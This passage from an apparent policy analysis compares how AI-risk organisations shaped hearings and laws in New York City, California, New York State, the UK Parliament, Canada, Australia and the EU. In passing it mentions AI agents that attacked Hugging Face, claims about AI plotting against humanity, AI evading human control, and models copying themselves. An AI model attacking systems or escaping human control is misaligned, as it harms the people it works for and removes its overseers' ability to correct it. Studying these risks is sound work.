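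OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also sent people to testify. Menin asked each of them to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered, "I don't know", and added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none of those was "remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage mattered less than the company's commitment to safety. According to Gioino, none of the four companies could quantify the risk.

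Menin was a little unfair to Dwyer. Malo Bourgon and Stuart Russell, who are far more worried than most people at OpenAI, also saw little point in a precise figure when Schumer asked for one in 2023. Dwyer then said companies should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that they can keep it under human control. That strict standard deserved more attention, and a council member could have asked whether OpenAI had such a case for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

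Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected Public Advocate, instead asked the companies which guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against, according to his office's *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026). The question was shrewd because a company can easily welcome "smart regulation", as Anthropic's Logan Graham did that day, without saying which rules it has in mind.

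The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. The council lets members of the public sign up to speak, so a small organisation doesn't need an invitation. But it may get only a couple of minutes late in the day, when most members have left.

The council also got the companies to attend, which Hawley had failed to do with OpenAI five days earlier. According to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), they sent policy and research staff rather than chief executives, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was not expected to send anyone, although it had responded to a subpoena. But a city has little power over how a company in California trains its models, though a state has more.

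### Sponsored bills in California and New York

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill. The sponsor helps write the text, recruits supporters and supplies witnesses for committee hearings. The main witnesses on each side usually get a few minutes each, after which anyone else in the room can go to the microphone and state their name, organisation and position. Committee staff then list the groups for and against in a published analysis. A sponsor can therefore take part in a hearing even if the committee's chair has never heard of it, as long as one legislator will carry its bill.

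Risk organisations helped sponsor SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode AI) and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

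| Bill | Outside groups behind it | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode, Economic Security California Action | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, several members of Congress | Passed; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | Technology and business associations | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
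| New York RAISE Act | Encode and Secure AI Project among its supporters | Andreessen Horowitz, technology associations | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes |

Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied to models based on their size and cost rather than on whether people used them in risky settings. He asked for advice from a group of academics whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Wiener drew on the group's report for SB 53, which dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement and relied mainly on disclosure and whistleblower protection. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

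Testimony played a smaller part in New York's RAISE Act. The state's legislative committees rarely hold public hearings on individual bills, so supporters mostly had to persuade Alex Bores and his colleagues in private. The version both chambers passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul's changes brought the law much closer to California's, but New York requires companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days.

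Nothing that risk organisations asked Congress for has got this far. But sponsoring a bill involves much more than testifying, so it would be a mistake to credit these laws to brief testimony. The two Californian bills had the same author, shared two of their three sponsors, and went before the same legislature and governor, so the groups had about equal access both times. They lost the bill that required audits and a kill switch but won the one that mainly required disclosure, which suggests that what they asked for mattered more than their access.

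### Written evidence in Westminster

A select committee of the British Parliament normally begins an inquiry by publishing its questions and inviting anyone to send written evidence. It then chooses witnesses for public sessions and publishes a report, usually with footnotes showing whose evidence supports a finding. The committee need not discuss every submission. The government is expected to reply within two months and can reject every recommendation, but it has to do so in writing, whereas witnesses before Congress have no assurance of a written reply.

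Legislators who heard from risk organisations were not at first convinced by them. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee accepted, however, that it could not rule out a catastrophe, and it wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk models.

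The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, went much further. It opened an inquiry in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions. Lord Alton, who chaired many of the sessions, was already interested in the risk of human extinction. In *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* (Alton, 2025), he says he quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on the existential threat from AI while chairing the inquiry that autumn.

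On 17 December 2025 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned two American professors, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville and Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), discusses extinction more directly than most hearings in Congress. Yampolskiy said that no AI company had published even a rigorous blog post explaining how it would control superintelligence. He advised Parliament never to let anyone build it, and to encourage AI that does one job, such as predicting protein shapes. He admitted that this would at best delay the problem.

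Mollick was more concerned with jobs, schools and mental health. He wanted officials to watch for harm and respond quickly, because people are bad at predicting what AI will do. He pointed out that in 2022 some of the world's best forecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that two companies' systems then did it. An error that large supports both professors. It makes a forecast that superintelligence is decades away less reassuring, but it is also a reason not to put much trust in Yampolskiy's estimate of about 90 per cent that human-level AI and its consequences will arrive within a few years.

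MIRI had no witness there, but Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, had received an unsolicited copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Swayne described Yudkowsky as "someone I have never heard of" and asked the witnesses how worried they were about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said "Eleven" and recommended the book. Mollick put himself at four or five, but told the committee not to let that discourage it from listening to "the 11s". Posting a book to a legislator is one of the cheapest forms of advocacy, and in this case it led to a question on the record.

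#### Who gave evidence, and what the committee recommended

UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* lists ten people who testified to the inquiry in January and February 2026. Three came from Google, Meta and Microsoft, three from regulators, two from smaller firms, and one was the minister for AI. The tenth was Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI that is safe by design. LawZero fits the definition of a risk organisation, although it builds technology as well as warning about it. A count by employer therefore gives risk organisations one of the ten witnesses in those sessions, and would class Yampolskiy, who argued for a complete ban, as an academic.

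The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its summary is about discrimination, privacy and access to remedies for people harmed by AI. The summary names no risk organisation, and the one witness it quotes, anonymously, was talking about economic growth.

Later in its report, the committee made a recommendation similar to what MIRI might propose. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the passage, which would prohibit anyone from developing or providing very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that risk very serious harm, including through "the capacity to evade effective human control". The committee's press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint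 Committee on Human Rights, 2026), gives subliminal techniques and the misuse of biometric data as examples of what Parliament might ban, but doesn't mention superintelligence.

The recommendation may have come from Yampolskiy's evidence, from Alton's existing concern, or from Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who was chair by the time the report came out. On 8 September, the day before the committee agreed the report, Sobel was due to present a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain and seek an international agreement against it. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI had drawn up the bill. Alton chaired the meeting that agreed the report, and a committee of both Houses doesn't simply adopt its chair's opinions. Still, the timing suggests that a risk organisation can influence a committee's report through a member as well as through evidence.

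Sobel's bill has little chance of becoming law. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, and bills from individual members rarely pass without its support. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support the bill but were exploring narrower measures on national security.

ControlAI has had more success in getting members to speak. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a House of Lords debate in January, by which time more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's campaign. In another Lords debate, which Westminster Brief reproduces, Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. ControlAI also says it advised on an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres in an emergency, and that more than ten MPs support the amendment. Legislators everywhere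 use outside help with speeches and amendments, but few acknowledge it, and without Fairfax's thanks a reader of the debate would probably have assumed the argument was his alone.

#### A second committee, without an open call

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence on 13 October. The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists eleven witnesses in three panels. The first panel included Kokotajlo, the researcher Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution. The second included representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the third included government officials.

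According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members put the first panel's evidence to the companies straight away. Hearing the companies after the first panel gives a small organisation's claims more weight, because a company has to respond to them in public. It also gives the company a fair chance to correct them.

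Some of the claims needed checking. In *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, Koopman (2026) reports that a former OpenAI researcher told the committee about an Anthropic employee who put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at 5 per cent. This estimate is second-hand and comes from one unnamed person.

Only four weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It identifies ten gaps in British law, including no power to halt a dangerous model, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no controls on how companies train and use models before release. The report also gives unusually direct evidence that members used what outsiders told them. Its statement that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks has a footnote citing answers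 between questions 6 and 23. Those answers very probably came from Kokotajlo's panel, since it opened the inquiry.

A footnote shows that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found the testimony useful, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Three weeks before the session, the committee had published its invitations to the companies in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). The invitations already covered compulsory testing before release and compulsory reporting of incidents, both of which are in the report. The published questions did not mention controls on unreleased models, so that recommendation more plausibly came from the witnesses, though members could have drawn the same lesson from news of the Hugging Face attack.

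This committee chose to invite witnesses and issue narrower calls for written evidence later, rather than start with a general call. The first of the narrower calls was on a global convention on AI safety. Kokotajlo therefore gave evidence in London, as in Washington, at a committee's invitation.

The chair, Liam Byrne, thinks the report influenced the prime minister, Andy Burnham. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) says that Burnham picked up many of the report's principles when he answered questions from MPs on 30 November. Byrne asked him about companies that use AI to improve AI without people involved, which is close to Kokotajlo's main warning. Burnham replied by reading from a letter that the government's AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was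 speeding up development. The letter is at least as likely as the committee's report to have influenced what Burnham said. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

### Canada, Australia and the European Union

Canada's House of Commons industry committee heard from Bengio in February 2024 during its study of the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. AI Governance and Safety Canada, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, also gave evidence. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament for reasons unrelated to AI.

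In 2024, an Australian Senate committee on adopting AI accepted public submissions, including one from Good Ancestors, a charity that works on catastrophic risks. The committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI, but in December 2025 the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws. The government did set up an AI safety institute, as Good Ancestors and others had urged.

European legislators have gone further. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act hardly dealt with general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute responded to the Commission's public consultation and spent the next two years pressing the Parliament and national governments to cover them. The final act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its preamble mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves. The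 institute had identified the gap early, but ChatGPT came out while the Parliament was still working on its position, and many members would then have wanted to cover general-purpose models regardless of what the institute told them.

### More effect than in Congress?

The record shows that risk organisations have had more effect outside Congress. California, New York and the European Union have binding rules for the developers of the most advanced models, and risk organisations worked on all three laws. A committee in Britain recommended prohibiting uncontrollable superintelligence, which no congressional committee has done.

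Political control explains part of the difference. Democrats held both chambers and the governorship in California and New York when those laws passed, while Republicans led Congress under a president who opposed strict rules. State bills also avoid the US Senate's 60-vote threshold. SB 53 would probably have failed in a state whose leaders shared Ted Cruz's views, even with the same groups sponsoring it.

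Labour has governed Britain with a large majority since July 2024, when the King's Speech said ministers would seek legislation on the most powerful AI models. More than two years later the government had not introduced a bill, even though British committees are far more open to outside evidence than those in Congress. ControlAI wrote a bill and found a legislator, Sobel, to introduce it, roughly as Encode had done with Wiener in Sacramento. Wiener could get his bill to a vote and then to the governor, but Sobel needs the government to give him parliamentary time, and it has already said it won't support him.
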